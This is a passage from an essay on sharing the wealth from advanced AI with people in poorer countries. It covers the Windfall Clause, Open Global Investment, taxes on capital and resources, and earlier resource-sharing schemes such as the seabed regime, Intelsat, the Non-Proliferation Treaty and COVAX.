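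The farmer in Bangladesh and the household beside a data centre have signed no contract that covers them. A government could accept the risk of catastrophe on its people's behalf, perhaps by joining an agreement like Plan A in return for a share of the wealth. But its people would face much of that risk whether it signed or not, so its signature would be weak evidence that the terms were fair.

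## How profits could be moved across borders

Compensating people like the agent in Cebu and the farmer in Bangladesh would require money from companies that are mostly in other countries. AI companies could promise to give away part of their future profits, people and governments abroad could buy shares in the companies, or governments could tax capital and natural resources and pass on the revenue.

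### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI firms sign a binding contract now to donate part of any extremely large future profits. A firm that already earns such profits has little reason to give them away, but while they seem unlikely, the expected cost of promising to do so is low. The paper suggests a rough threshold of yearly profits equal to 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The threshold is relative to the world economy because a sum that seems huge today might be ordinary in a much larger economy.

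The donation rises in brackets, like an income tax. O’Keefe and colleagues give this schedule as an illustration:

| Part of the firm's yearly profit, as a share of gross world product | Portion donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

If gross world product is $110 trillion, a firm that earns 2% of it makes $2.2 trillion before tax and owes:

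First $110 billion: nothing

Next $990 billion: 1%, or $9.9 billion

Last $1.1 trillion: 20%, or $220 billion

The total is about $230 billion, a little over 10% of the firm's profit. If it were divided equally among everyone alive, each person would get $28 a year. If it all went to the poorest tenth, each of them would get about $280 a year, or 77 cents a day.

Because each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket, a firm always keeps more by earning more. The small payments in the second bracket give the firm practice in paying and would help show a court that the firm meant to be bound. In 2020 Saudi Aramco was the only company with profits above 0.1% of gross world product, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history whose profits had reached 1%.

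The schedule would raise much less money if several companies shared the profits. One firm earning 10% of world product would owe about $2 trillion, but ten firms earning 1% each would together owe $99 billion. Several companies already share the income from each AI model, so AI could produce a windfall without any one company's share passing the threshold.

Profit is also an awkward trigger for payments. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026 but reported a loss of about $80 billion, because its rising share price increased the value of notes it had issued. O'Keefe and colleagues consider using a company's market value instead. Companies can't easily lower their market value without upsetting shareholders, but under this rule a company might owe money in a year when it made no profit.

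### Whether a firm may sign and whether it must pay

Directors of an American company must act in its interests, but the law in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, allows charitable gifts, and courts there rarely overrule directors' business decisions. The gifts must be reasonable, and Delaware courts use the limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. The $230 billion donation in the example is slightly above that limit, and a firm earning 10% of world product would give away 18% of its profit.

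O’Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the firm signs. Suppose that a firm has a 1% chance of owing $230 billion in twenty years and discounts the future at 10% a year. The cost today is:

0.01 × $230 billion / 1.1^20 ≈ $340 million

A large company might well consider this a fair price for public goodwill, easier recruitment and a lower risk of hostile regulation. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The options eventually yielded more than $5.3 billion, but they were reasonable pay for the head of a company that investors had valued at $100 million earlier that year.

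This defence weakens as a windfall becomes more likely. Investors do not seem to expect one yet. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion in November. If investors pay twenty times a company's yearly profit, that valuation implies eventual profits of about $100 billion a year, less than a tenth of the windfall threshold.

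Making the firm pay could be harder than getting it to sign. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* warns that a firm which broke its promise could argue in court that the recipients' losses were too remote to justify damages. It suggests stating in the contract that a windfall is not "remote speculation" and having both sides agree in advance on experts to calculate the damages. It also advises against making the contract a pure gift, since courts often refuse to enforce a promise made for nothing in return.

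This advice is in tension with the argument for letting directors sign. The directors need a windfall to be unlikely enough that the promise is cheap, while the recipients need it to be likely enough that a court would take it seriously. A 1% chance of $230 billion could satisfy both, but a company that wanted to get out of the promise would probably cite its own low estimates.

The firm would pay the money to a separate body, which would decide how to spend it. O'Keefe and colleagues want this body to spend effectively, answer for its decisions and give everyone some say, perhaps through elections or a right to sue its managers. They also think firms may not sign without some influence over the spending. They leave open whether to divide the money between countries equally, by population or by need. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* objects to letting a chief executive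 direct the money personally. This seems right, because control over $230 billion a year would give chief executives another reason to race.

### When rivals would join

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models mathematically when competing firms would sign such a clause. Each firm chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, equal to the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins the race. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing.

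Suppose that the leader's capability is greater than its rival's by an amount Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the rival would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also roughly what it could then expect to gain. By letting the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. It therefore holds back as long as:

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that still keeps it ahead of its rival. With a lead of 0.2 and e at 0.5, that safety level is 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster.

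Now suppose that both firms have promised to give half the prize to good causes, and value each donated dollar at 80 cents. Losing is then less bad for a firm, because half the prize goes to these causes whoever wins. The same reasoning gives a safety level of 0.72. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65, even though it gives away half the prize if it wins, and the rival's rises from 0.20 to 0.47.

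In a typical race between two firms, Bova and colleagues find that both would gain from promising to donate even the whole prize if they valued each donated dollar at 60 cents or more. Encouragingly, joining becomes more attractive when there are more competitors or greater hostility, because a disaster is then more likely without the clause.

However, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single refusal would release all the others. Chinese open-weight developers are about three months behind the leaders, so the clause would need signatures from firms in at least two rival countries. A firm far enough ahead to take full safety precautions without the clause would also lose by joining.

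The model is better at explaining why firms would sign than why the winner would pay. Bova and colleagues show that firms would rarely want to withdraw during the race, but once the race is over, the danger has passed. In the example above, the winner would then gain 1 by keeping the whole prize and 0.9 by keeping its promise. It might also be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

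OpenAI used to limit its investors' profits. Under the structure it adopted in 2019, its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the investors' limits was to go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI dropped the cap in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders now own the same ordinary stock, which can gain value without limit as the company grows. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company and received a 26% stake. It will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

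Suppose, for simplicity, that the investors' caps added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI eventually paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the old cap but $260 billion from its new 26% stake. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get $9 trillion under the cap but only $2.6 trillion from its stake. The extra shares would narrow this difference. The new structure is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does fairly well, but probably much worse in a windfall, when there would be most to share. Mowshowitz estimates in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit lost hundreds of billions of dollars.

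The foundation is still very rich. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced that the foundation would start by committing $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting against AI's risks. People in poor countries could benefit from both, but neither is specifically for them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.025% of the value of those holdings at the end of the year. The restructuring had happened only two months earlier, so the foundation's giving may rise a great deal.

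OpenAI has also reportedly offered the US government between 1% and 5% of its shares for a fund that would share the returns with citizens, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Because the fund would be for American citizens, Kenyans, for example, would receive nothing from it. At the end of 2025, 1% of OpenAI was worth about $5 billion, more than the $3 billion target for the UN's proposed Global Fund on AI.

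Anthropic's best-known promises are its founders' personal pledges to give away 80% of their wealth. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* that all seven have made the pledge. Other employees have promised to donate shares, and the company will match their gifts. Forbes put each founder's wealth at $3.7 billion, which makes the founders' pledges worth about $21 billion. The company's value has since risen roughly eightfold, so these pledges could now be worth about $170 billion if the founders have kept the same share of the company. But the founders decide where the money goes, and Fore notes criticism that most people who signed the Giving Pledge, a similar promise, have not yet kept it.

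A Windfall Clause would tie a company's donations to its profits, which neither company has promised to do. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market listing documents leave the company some "wiggle room" on its promise to benefit humanity.

### Open Global Investment

A country that doubts such promises could try to own part of the companies instead. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that companies develop advanced AI under government regulation and sell shares to people and governments worldwide. This is already close to how the industry works. In Bostrom's most detailed example, one American company leads, and investors from any single country may own at most, say, 20% of it. Anyone can buy shares with one vote each, but only citizens of countries that accept common rules on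 AI can buy shares with ten votes or more.

Foreign shareholders would profit from the company's success, so their governments would have less reason to race against it. Rich and powerful shareholders in many countries would also have a personal interest in defending its property rights. Bostrom considers this arrangement more realistic than a project run by the United Nations, which might take years to negotiate and which those now in power would have little reason to support.

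Poor people could afford very few shares. Bostrom accepts this but argues that the likely alternatives are worse. The comparison uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. For the world's shares it is around 0.90 to 0.92. If the United States nationalised advanced AI and gave every American an equal stake, it would be about 0.96. This is a fair point against nationalisation, but Malawi would own almost nothing in either case.

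Constantin reports that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 in November. At that price, one share costs 37 days' income for someone living on $3 a day. Bostrom suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for people who can't afford them. Buying one for each of the poorest 820 million people would cost about $91 billion and give them around 4.5% of the company. If Anthropic's profits later reached 2% of world product, each share's portion would be about $120 a year before tax, more than four times the $28 per person from the Windfall Clause, but if Anthropic failed, the money spent on the shares would be lost.

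Poor countries don't become richer by buying shares in AI companies at the market price. A government that spends $1 billion on them has $1 billion less for clinics, and gets shares that other investors also value at $1 billion. The better argument for buying them is insurance. A Philippine pension fund with AI shares would gain most if AI became very profitable, which is also when the country's call-centre workers would be most likely to lose their jobs.

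Full insurance would be very expensive, though, because low- and middle-income countries would need almost 40% of AI rents to avoid falling further behind. Buying 40% of Anthropic alone would have cost $600 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation in AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026).

Much of the gain also goes to private investors before the public can buy shares. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They expect it to keep rising because firms' value increasingly lies in secret technology that small investors cannot assess. Anthropic was worth $4.1 billion in spring 2023, so nearly all of its growth came before its listing. By then its investors included the state funds of three rich places, Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi (Fortune, 2026).

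This obstacle is smaller now. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November. Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026) adds that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer for individual investors. But those shares were only about 1% of the company.

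Even countries that can afford shares might lose them or the income from them. The host government could nationalise the company, force foreigners to sell or impose a special tax. Bostrom wants the government to promise not to do this, preferably in laws and treaties. He also wants some of the data centres to be in other countries, which could seize them if the government broke its promise. This might deter a government from breaking its promise for a small gain. If the gain were very large, the promise would face the same commitment problem as a promise between states, and the seized chips would lose most of their value within a few years. A promise not to impose a special tax on AI profits would also make it harder to help people who own no shares.

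Shares may not bring much influence either. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that its founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. Kenya could buy ordinary shares and receive any dividends but still have hardly any say in what Anthropic builds.

### Taxing capital

Governments could tax AI's owners without their consent. Trammell and Patel argue that, once machines do all the work, a worldwide tax on capital with higher rates for richer owners will be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. The main difficulty is that investors can move their capital to countries that don't tax it.

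Suppose that an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. The investor leaves existing factories where they are but puts all new investment in the other country. If capital earns a return of r a year and the investor reinvests all of it, then after t years the ratio of capital in the low-tax country to capital in the high-tax country is:

2(1 + r)^t − 1

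At a return of 5%, the low-tax country has twice as much capital after a little over eight years. At a return of 100%, which might be possible if robot factories built more robot factories, this takes about seven months. Capital would shift even faster if chips and robots wore out or went out of date, because the investor would replace them in the low-tax country.

Automation would also give capital more places to go. A factory without workers doesn't have to be in a country with skilled people. It could eventually be in international waters or in space, where perhaps no country would have the right to tax it. Today other countries can put pressure on a tax haven because its economy is small. Trammell and Patel warn that a haven full of self-copying factories could soon outgrow the rest of the world and ignore that pressure.

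A capital tax would therefore need nearly every important country to take part. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax, so such agreements are possible. But in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American companies from the main rules. Even a successful tax would not automatically help poor countries, because the governments that collected it could spend it at home. Trammell and Patel call the hope of redistribution between countries "even more utopian".

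### Taxing natural resources

Nobody can move a copper mine to a tax haven, and taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it. Taxes on natural resources therefore avoid the worst problem with taxes on capital, but they can't raise more than the resources earn, because nobody would want to own land if the tax on it were more than it could earn in rent.

Resource owners receive about 5% of world income, or $5.5 trillion a year. Pogge's proposal to raise 1% of world output would take a fifth of this income. Governments already collect part of it through royalties and state oil companies. It is also hard to separate the value of a farm's soil from the value of its irrigation. A resource tax could still pay for a great deal of poverty relief, but it would leave most of the income from chips and robots untouched. It might raise much more later if land became scarce.

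### Which assets to share

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) surveys many proposals, including a basic income, state-issued permits for robots, and taxes on chips, land, energy and the text that models produce. It assumes that production needs both thinking and physical equipment, and that neither can replace the other. Under these assumptions, people's work remains scarce and wages stay important while AI is only a tool. Once AI can do all essential thinking, equipment such as chips and robots becomes the scarce input, and its owners eventually receive nearly all income.

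Growiec and colleagues conclude that two policies are most likely to reduce inequality permanently. Governments could give everyone a share of this equipment, which economists call universal basic capital, or they could tax capital and pay everyone a basic income that rises with capital's earnings. If they are right, a Windfall Clause signed only by model developers would not cover most of the profits, so chipmakers, cloud providers and robot manufacturers would have to sign too.

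A country that owns little AI equipment has little to distribute. Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality within a country is the same whether foreigners or an independent AI take the profits. Nigeria could give every Nigerian an equal share of Nigerian-owned capital and still fall far behind the United States.

The routes compare as follows, assuming that world income is $110 trillion and that capital earns 30% of it:

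| Route | Possible yearly sum | Who would enforce it | Who would receive money abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | $230 billion from a firm earning 2% of world product | Courts in the firm's home country | Whoever the spending body chose |
| Open Global Investment | No fixed sum, since profits follow ownership | Courts and government in the host country | People and governments with shares |
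| 10% tax on capital income | $3.3 trillion | Nearly all major governments together | Nobody, unless governments agreed to share |
| 10% tax on resource income | $550 billion | Each government on its own territory | Nobody, unless governments agreed to share |

Taxes on capital could raise by far the most, but they need the most cooperation and could leave poor countries with nothing. The Windfall Clause is better designed to reach people everywhere, but it raises almost nothing unless one company becomes enormous and then keeps its promise. Poor countries can already buy shares in listed companies without a new treaty, but they can't afford many.

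The most practical option may be for AI companies to give shares to a fund for low- and middle-income countries before any windfall arrives. OpenAI's reported offer of shares to the US government suggests that at least one company is willing to give some away. The fund would then own the shares and wouldn't depend on a company keeping a promise, and its part of the profits wouldn't shrink if the company moved its factories. A host government could still confiscate the shares.

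## What earlier schemes for sharing global resources delivered

Governments have tried before to share things that only a few of them could use, including seabed minerals, satellite orbits, a satellite telephone network, nuclear technology and COVID-19 vaccines. These attempts give some evidence on whether strong states keep sharing something once it becomes valuable.

### Minerals on the deep seabed

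In November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned that the few countries able to reach the ocean floor might soon divide it among themselves. Polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, cover large parts of the Pacific floor. Pardo proposed treating the seabed beyond national limits as the common heritage of mankind, which means that a resource belongs to humanity as a whole and an international body manages it and shares the proceeds. By contrast, anyone may catch and keep fish on the high seas. Pardo thought the new body could take in about $6 billion a year by 1975, most of it for poor countries.

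That estimate assumed countries would claim only a narrow strip of sea. Instead, the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives each coastal state the resources within 200 nautical miles of its shore. These zones cover more than a third of the ocean and hold nearly all the known offshore oil. Coastal states thus kept the resources that were already valuable and agreed to share only those farther out.

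To manage the rest, the Convention created the International Seabed Authority (ISA), based in Jamaica. To mine there, a company from a rich country must normally propose an area big enough for two mines of equal value. The ISA reserves one half for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Because the ISA chooses which half, the applicant has a reason to divide the area fairly. The 1982 text also required miners to sell their technology to the Enterprise and governments to help finance its first mine, and it limited seabed production to protect mines on land.

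The United States refused to sign, and most other industrial countries did not ratify. A 1994 agreement removed all three obligations and let groups of industrial countries block decisions in the ISA's council. Most of those countries then joined, but the United States still has not. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), the members elected Italy to the council this summer on the understanding that it would give up its seat if the United States joined.

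The ISA has issued exploration contracts for 25 years, but nobody has yet mined the seabed commercially, so 59 years after Pardo's speech there are no royalties to share. The ISA has been writing its mining rules since 2014. Pradeep Singh of the Oceano Azul Foundation ruled out their adoption this year, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026), and 46 countries want a moratorium or pause. The rules for dividing the money are even less advanced. *ISA rules leave seabed mining stuck without benefit sharing* dates the first draft framework to 2024 and cites two legal scholars, Aline Jaeckel and Erik van Doorn, who argue that the ISA cannot lawfully approve any mine without such rules. The ISA could pay governments directly by a formula. Its *A collective vision of a shared future* describes an alternative, a Common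 Heritage Fund that would invest in ocean research and skills.

There may be little money to divide, because early income would first cover the ISA's costs and compensation for developing countries that mine the same metals on land. At the July meeting, the campaign group Oceans North cited a model in which land producers lose $1.9 billion in a peak year of seabed mining, far more than the ISA would earn. Bombaka and Tippet's *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, commissioned by Greenpeace, which opposes seabed mining, concludes that developing countries would receive virtually nothing under current proposals. Another remaining problem is that a country could attract miners by hardly taxing them. ISA members are considering an extra charge to make up the difference, and a presentation by the International Seabed Authority (2026) reports that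 two model mines would then pay an average effective tax rate of 43%.

Meanwhile the United States is considering applications to mine in the same waters without the ISA's approval. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under a 1980 law. ASIL Insights (2025) treats the order as a return to an older arrangement, in which the United States and several allies recognised each other's seabed claims outside the treaty. In the main nodule zone, between Mexico and Hawaii, companies have sought or obtained American rights to an area half as large as the one the ISA has designated for mining, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. About 80,000 square kilometres of the area under American claims overlaps the areas reserved for the Enterprise and developing countries.

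The leading applicant, The Metals Company, expects a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Two of its subsidiaries hold ISA exploration contracts, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, and Greenpeace complains that data they collected under those contracts helped a third subsidiary apply to the US government. An American permit might be worth less than it seems, because a company's domestic rights "are not secured internationally", as a 2017 US government notice quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Interest in Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* warned. Conservation groups have also sued over the handling of the application, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining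 Exploration Permit* (2026).

The United States never agreed to the sharing rules, and the countries that did have not yet had to give anything up, so this is not a broken promise. Jaeckel, Ardron and Gjerde (2016) called the common heritage principle "largely untested", and ten years later it still is. The case shows that the rules became weaker before there was any money to share, and that a state strong enough to stay outside them can put them at risk. Asteroid mining, like seabed mining, has no income yet, and the Moon Agreement of 1979 applies the same common heritage principle to it. AI is already earning its owners money, so a negotiation that took thirty years would end long after most of the gains had been claimed.

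### Positions above the equator

A satellite 35,786 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it appears to stand still and a fixed dish on the ground can point at it. Satellites that use the same frequencies must keep some distance apart, and if each needs two degrees of the circle, there is room for only 180.

In 1976 Colombia, Indonesia, Kenya and other countries on the equator claimed the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory. Their Bogotá Declaration required permission to station a satellite there, and called the parts above the open sea common heritage. Countries with satellites rejected the claim, citing the Outer Space Treaty's ban on national appropriation, and the claim never gained recognition.

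But the complaint behind the claim was fair. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, registered orbital positions on a first-come basis, so countries without a space programme could expect the best ones to be taken. At a conference that ended in 1988, ITU members agreed to reserve at least one position for every member, with 800 megahertz of radio spectrum. That is enough for about 22 standard 36-megahertz channels, which was a useful capacity for a satellite at the time.

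For 38 years, the strong states have kept this promise to reserve positions in orbit. They gave up little, because the reserved positions used frequencies that few satellites then needed, and the first-come rule still applied to most other frequencies. The promise has delivered little, since few poor countries have ever put a satellite in their reserved position, and the right to one is of limited use to a country that cannot afford a satellite.

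Some countries offered operators orbital positions that they could not use themselves. Around 1990 Tonga, with about 100,000 people, applied for 16 positions under the first-come rule. After protests from Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, it settled for six and offered them at about $2 million a year each. Leasing all six would have brought in about $12 million a year, or $120 per Tongan, but a company partly owned by the royal family held the rights. Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru later let the operator SES use a position they held jointly, in return for some of the satellite's capacity. Other governments and companies hoarded positions by registering "paper satellites" that they had no firm plans to build. The ITU responded by charging fees and requiring registered positions to be brought into use within seven years.

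An orbital position does not wear out, so a country that needs thirty years to build a satellite loses only the use of its reserved position in the meantime. A reserved stock of AI chips would be nearly worthless long before then. Reservation might therefore work much better for asteroids or distant stars than for compute.

### Intelsat

Intelsat owned and ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat began. In the early 1960s the United States led in satellite communications and could have built a network alone. It chose to share one because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and because the telephone company AT&T would probably have served only rich countries.

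The founding agreements of 1964 brought in the European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members contributed capital and paid for the service they used. In exchange, they received a return on their investment, access to the technical information and the right to own their ground stations. Each member's votes depended on its expected use, which gave the United States 60.1%. New members could dilute that share, but never below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision required 12.5% of the votes in addition to the United States' share, so it needed at least some European support. If members could not agree on a budget or a launch within 60 days, the additional share required fell to 8.5%. This was the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it indefinitely.

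They accepted these temporary terms because the United States had promised to negotiate permanent ones later. Talks began in 1969. Under the new agreements, which took effect in 1973, no country could hold more than 40% of the votes however much it used the system, and the American company that managed the satellites had to hand over to Intelsat's own staff by 1979. This is the clearest of the five cases in which a strong state gave up power it had promised to give up.

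Intelsat also produced good results. It had satellites over every inhabited region by 1969, five years after its founding. Its yearly charge for one end of a telephone circuit fell from $32,000 in 1965 to under $5,000 by the early 1980s, even before allowing for inflation. Poor countries gained from a rule that Intelsat charge all customers the same price. When competition forced it to cut prices on busy routes between rich countries, it had to cut them on quiet routes to poor countries as well.

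The same rule helped to end the arrangement. Rich countries had less reason to support a common network once they had regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and the end of the Cold War removed the United States' political motive for supporting it. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001. The United States had also limited its help earlier, agreeing to launch Symphonie, a French and German satellite, only if it did not compete commercially with Intelsat. That condition helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane.

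Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* draws heavily on Intelsat in proposing a single international AI project. But the American negotiators of 1964 expected their lead to shrink, so what they gave up in 1973 was something they would probably have lost anyway. A country that expected to reach superintelligence during the temporary period could promise almost anything about the permanent one. Forethought also points out that the United States might be less willing to make such a trade if its dominance were growing. However, the United States did not need its allies' technology to build satellites, but it does need it to make chips, so its allies could now ask for more.

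### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but most of the technology went directly from one country to another. Under this programme, Atoms for Peace, the United States supplied research reactors and exported more than 25 tons of highly enriched uranium to about 30 countries, which promised to use them peacefully.

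The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, turned such promises into a general bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits all parties, including the five nuclear powers of the time, to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has done fairly well if judged by how few countries have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries would have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. Nobody knows how much of this is due to the treaty, because American protection also gave countries such as Germany and Japan a reason not to build a bomb.

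The other side of the bargain, sharing nuclear technology and disarming, has delivered less. Only about 30 countries generate nuclear power, and South Africa has the only working nuclear power station in Africa. The IAEA's technical aid programme spends roughly $100 million a year in some 150 countries, an average of less than $1 million each. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, but all five of the original nuclear powers still have nuclear weapons.

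Some of the technology was also used to make weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor from Canada, with heavy water from the United States, and described the test as a peaceful explosion. A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Supplier countries tightened their export rules after the Indian test, which made the promised technology harder for everyone to get. In 2008 they exempted India, which had never joined the treaty, so it could keep its weapons and still get the civilian nuclear trade that other countries had been promised for giving up the option of a bomb.

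In a later and smaller scheme, the IAEA keeps 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, roughly enough to fill one large reactor, for countries that cannot buy fuel because of a political dispute. The United States, the European Union, a private foundation and others paid for it in advance. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) mentions this fuel bank among the precedents for a partnership that would give poorer countries access to advanced AI. A neutral country could similarly hold chips or a copy of a model, but the chips or model would need replacing every few years, unlike uranium.

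Nuclear weapons differ from AI mainly in that a country can give them up and still become rich, as South Korea has. If the most capable AI also produced most of the world's income, giving it up would cost a country much more, and access to a weaker system would be poor compensation. Copying a stolen model is also much easier than building a centrifuge plant from stolen drawings.

### COVAX

COVAX was set up in 2020 to share COVID-19 vaccines, before anyone knew which would work. The vaccine alliance Gavi, the World Health Organization and the research funder CEPI planned to buy doses of many candidates for nearly every country. Richer countries would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for those of 92 poorer ones. Each country would first receive enough for a fifth of its people. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021.

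Joining COVAX insured a rich country against the failure of its own chosen vaccine. But it could buy more insurance by dealing with manufacturers directly, and most did. By late 2020, countries with 14% of the world's people had reserved 53% of the doses of the most promising vaccines. Canada had ordered enough to vaccinate everyone there about five times over. COVAX had less money early on and ended up further back in the queue. It relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, and in the spring of 2021 India, a middle-income country, also put its own citizens first, halting most vaccine exports to deal with its outbreak.

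COVAX delivered about 900 million doses by the end of 2021, 45% of its target. By then, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with roughly three-quarters in high-income countries. Supply was plentiful by 2022, partly because rich countries were donating doses they no longer needed, some of them close to expiry. COVAX reached nearly 2 billion doses before it closed at the end of 2023. Gavi estimates that it prevented 2.7 million deaths in the poorer countries, but many people there died before they could get a vaccine.

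Canada's extra doses would have been worth far more to people in Malawi. Canada kept its place in the queue anyway because it did not know which orders would succeed, and its government would have had to answer to voters if vaccine ran short. The extra doses became less valuable to Canada, and so easier to share, only after the danger at home had passed. Countries racing to build advanced AI might likewise share generously only once they felt safe, which could be too late for others. AI is easier to share than vaccine in one respect, because a published model can run in Ottawa and Lilongwe at the same time if both have the chips, while each dose could go to only one person.

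### Features of the schemes that lasted

The strongest states had different reasons to want others to take part, and the promises differed in how definite they were:

| Scheme | Why strong states needed others | What each country could count on |
|---|---|---|
| Seabed | For secure legal title to a mine | A share under a formula nobody has agreed |
| Orbital positions | To prevent radio interference | A particular position and amount of spectrum |
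| Intelsat | To have someone to call, and allies in the Cold War | Service at a uniform price, and votes in line with use |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | To stop the spread of weapons | A right to seek technology, but no fixed amount |
| COVAX | As a backup supply, and to slow new variants | Doses for a fifth of its people, at no fixed date |

Sharing lasted longest where powerful states kept needing something from the others. A telephone network is more useful to an American caller if it includes Kenya, and a satellite operator in Luxembourg loses money if the operators of nearby satellites ignore the rules. Rich countries had much less reason to stay committed to COVAX once they had their own doses. A scheme for AI would last longer if the leading countries had a continuing need for something its members provided, such as inspections or chips, than if they paid members once for a concession.

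Definite promises also worked better than vague ones. Any government can check whether the ITU still reserves its orbital position, but a developing country cannot tell how much it is owed from the seabed. Setting shares early helps because governments give up future gains more easily than present ones, but early agreement on a principle alone was not enough for the seabed. In Intelsat's case, the promise to renegotiate helped too.

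Powerful states mostly shared what they could spare. They reserved frequencies for other countries that they hardly used themselves, sold reactors but kept their nuclear weapons, and donated vaccines after vaccinating their own people. This record is mildly encouraging for plans to share money and medicine, but discouraging for plans to share control.

Five cases support these conclusions only weakly. If Intelsat and the orbital positions count as promises kept and the other three do not, the true success rate of such promises could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 78%, even assuming a random sample and no prior opinion about the rate. The sample is not random, because people remember the famous schemes. Including GPS, which the United States provides free to anyone on Earth, would have made the record look better, and including schemes that strong states refused even to discuss would have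 made it look worse. The cases are also not independent, since the United States was central to all of them, and several of their features varied together. Intelsat had temporary terms, a useful product and Cold War motives behind it, so its success cannot show which of these mattered most. None of the five resources gave its owner enough power to ignore every other country afterwards, as superintelligence might.

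## What the law says about taking resources in space

Nobody yet earns money from mining the Moon or an asteroid, so governments could still agree on who gets the proceeds before anyone has much to lose. Any agreement would start from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 115 countries have joined, including the United States, Russia, China and India. Its negotiators worried mainly about weapons and a race to claim territory, and they did not include a rule on mining.

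### The Outer Space Treaty

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty requires countries to use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", whatever their level of development. It also leaves every country free to explore and use space on equal terms. Article I can therefore support both a poor country's request for a share of what is mined and a rich country's claim that it may mine without permission. *Inclusive Space Law* (Deplano, 2023) identifies three strands of state practice, each interpreting the duty to share benefits differently. A 1996 UN declaration favours the less demanding interpretations, because it leaves countries free to decide how they cooperate.

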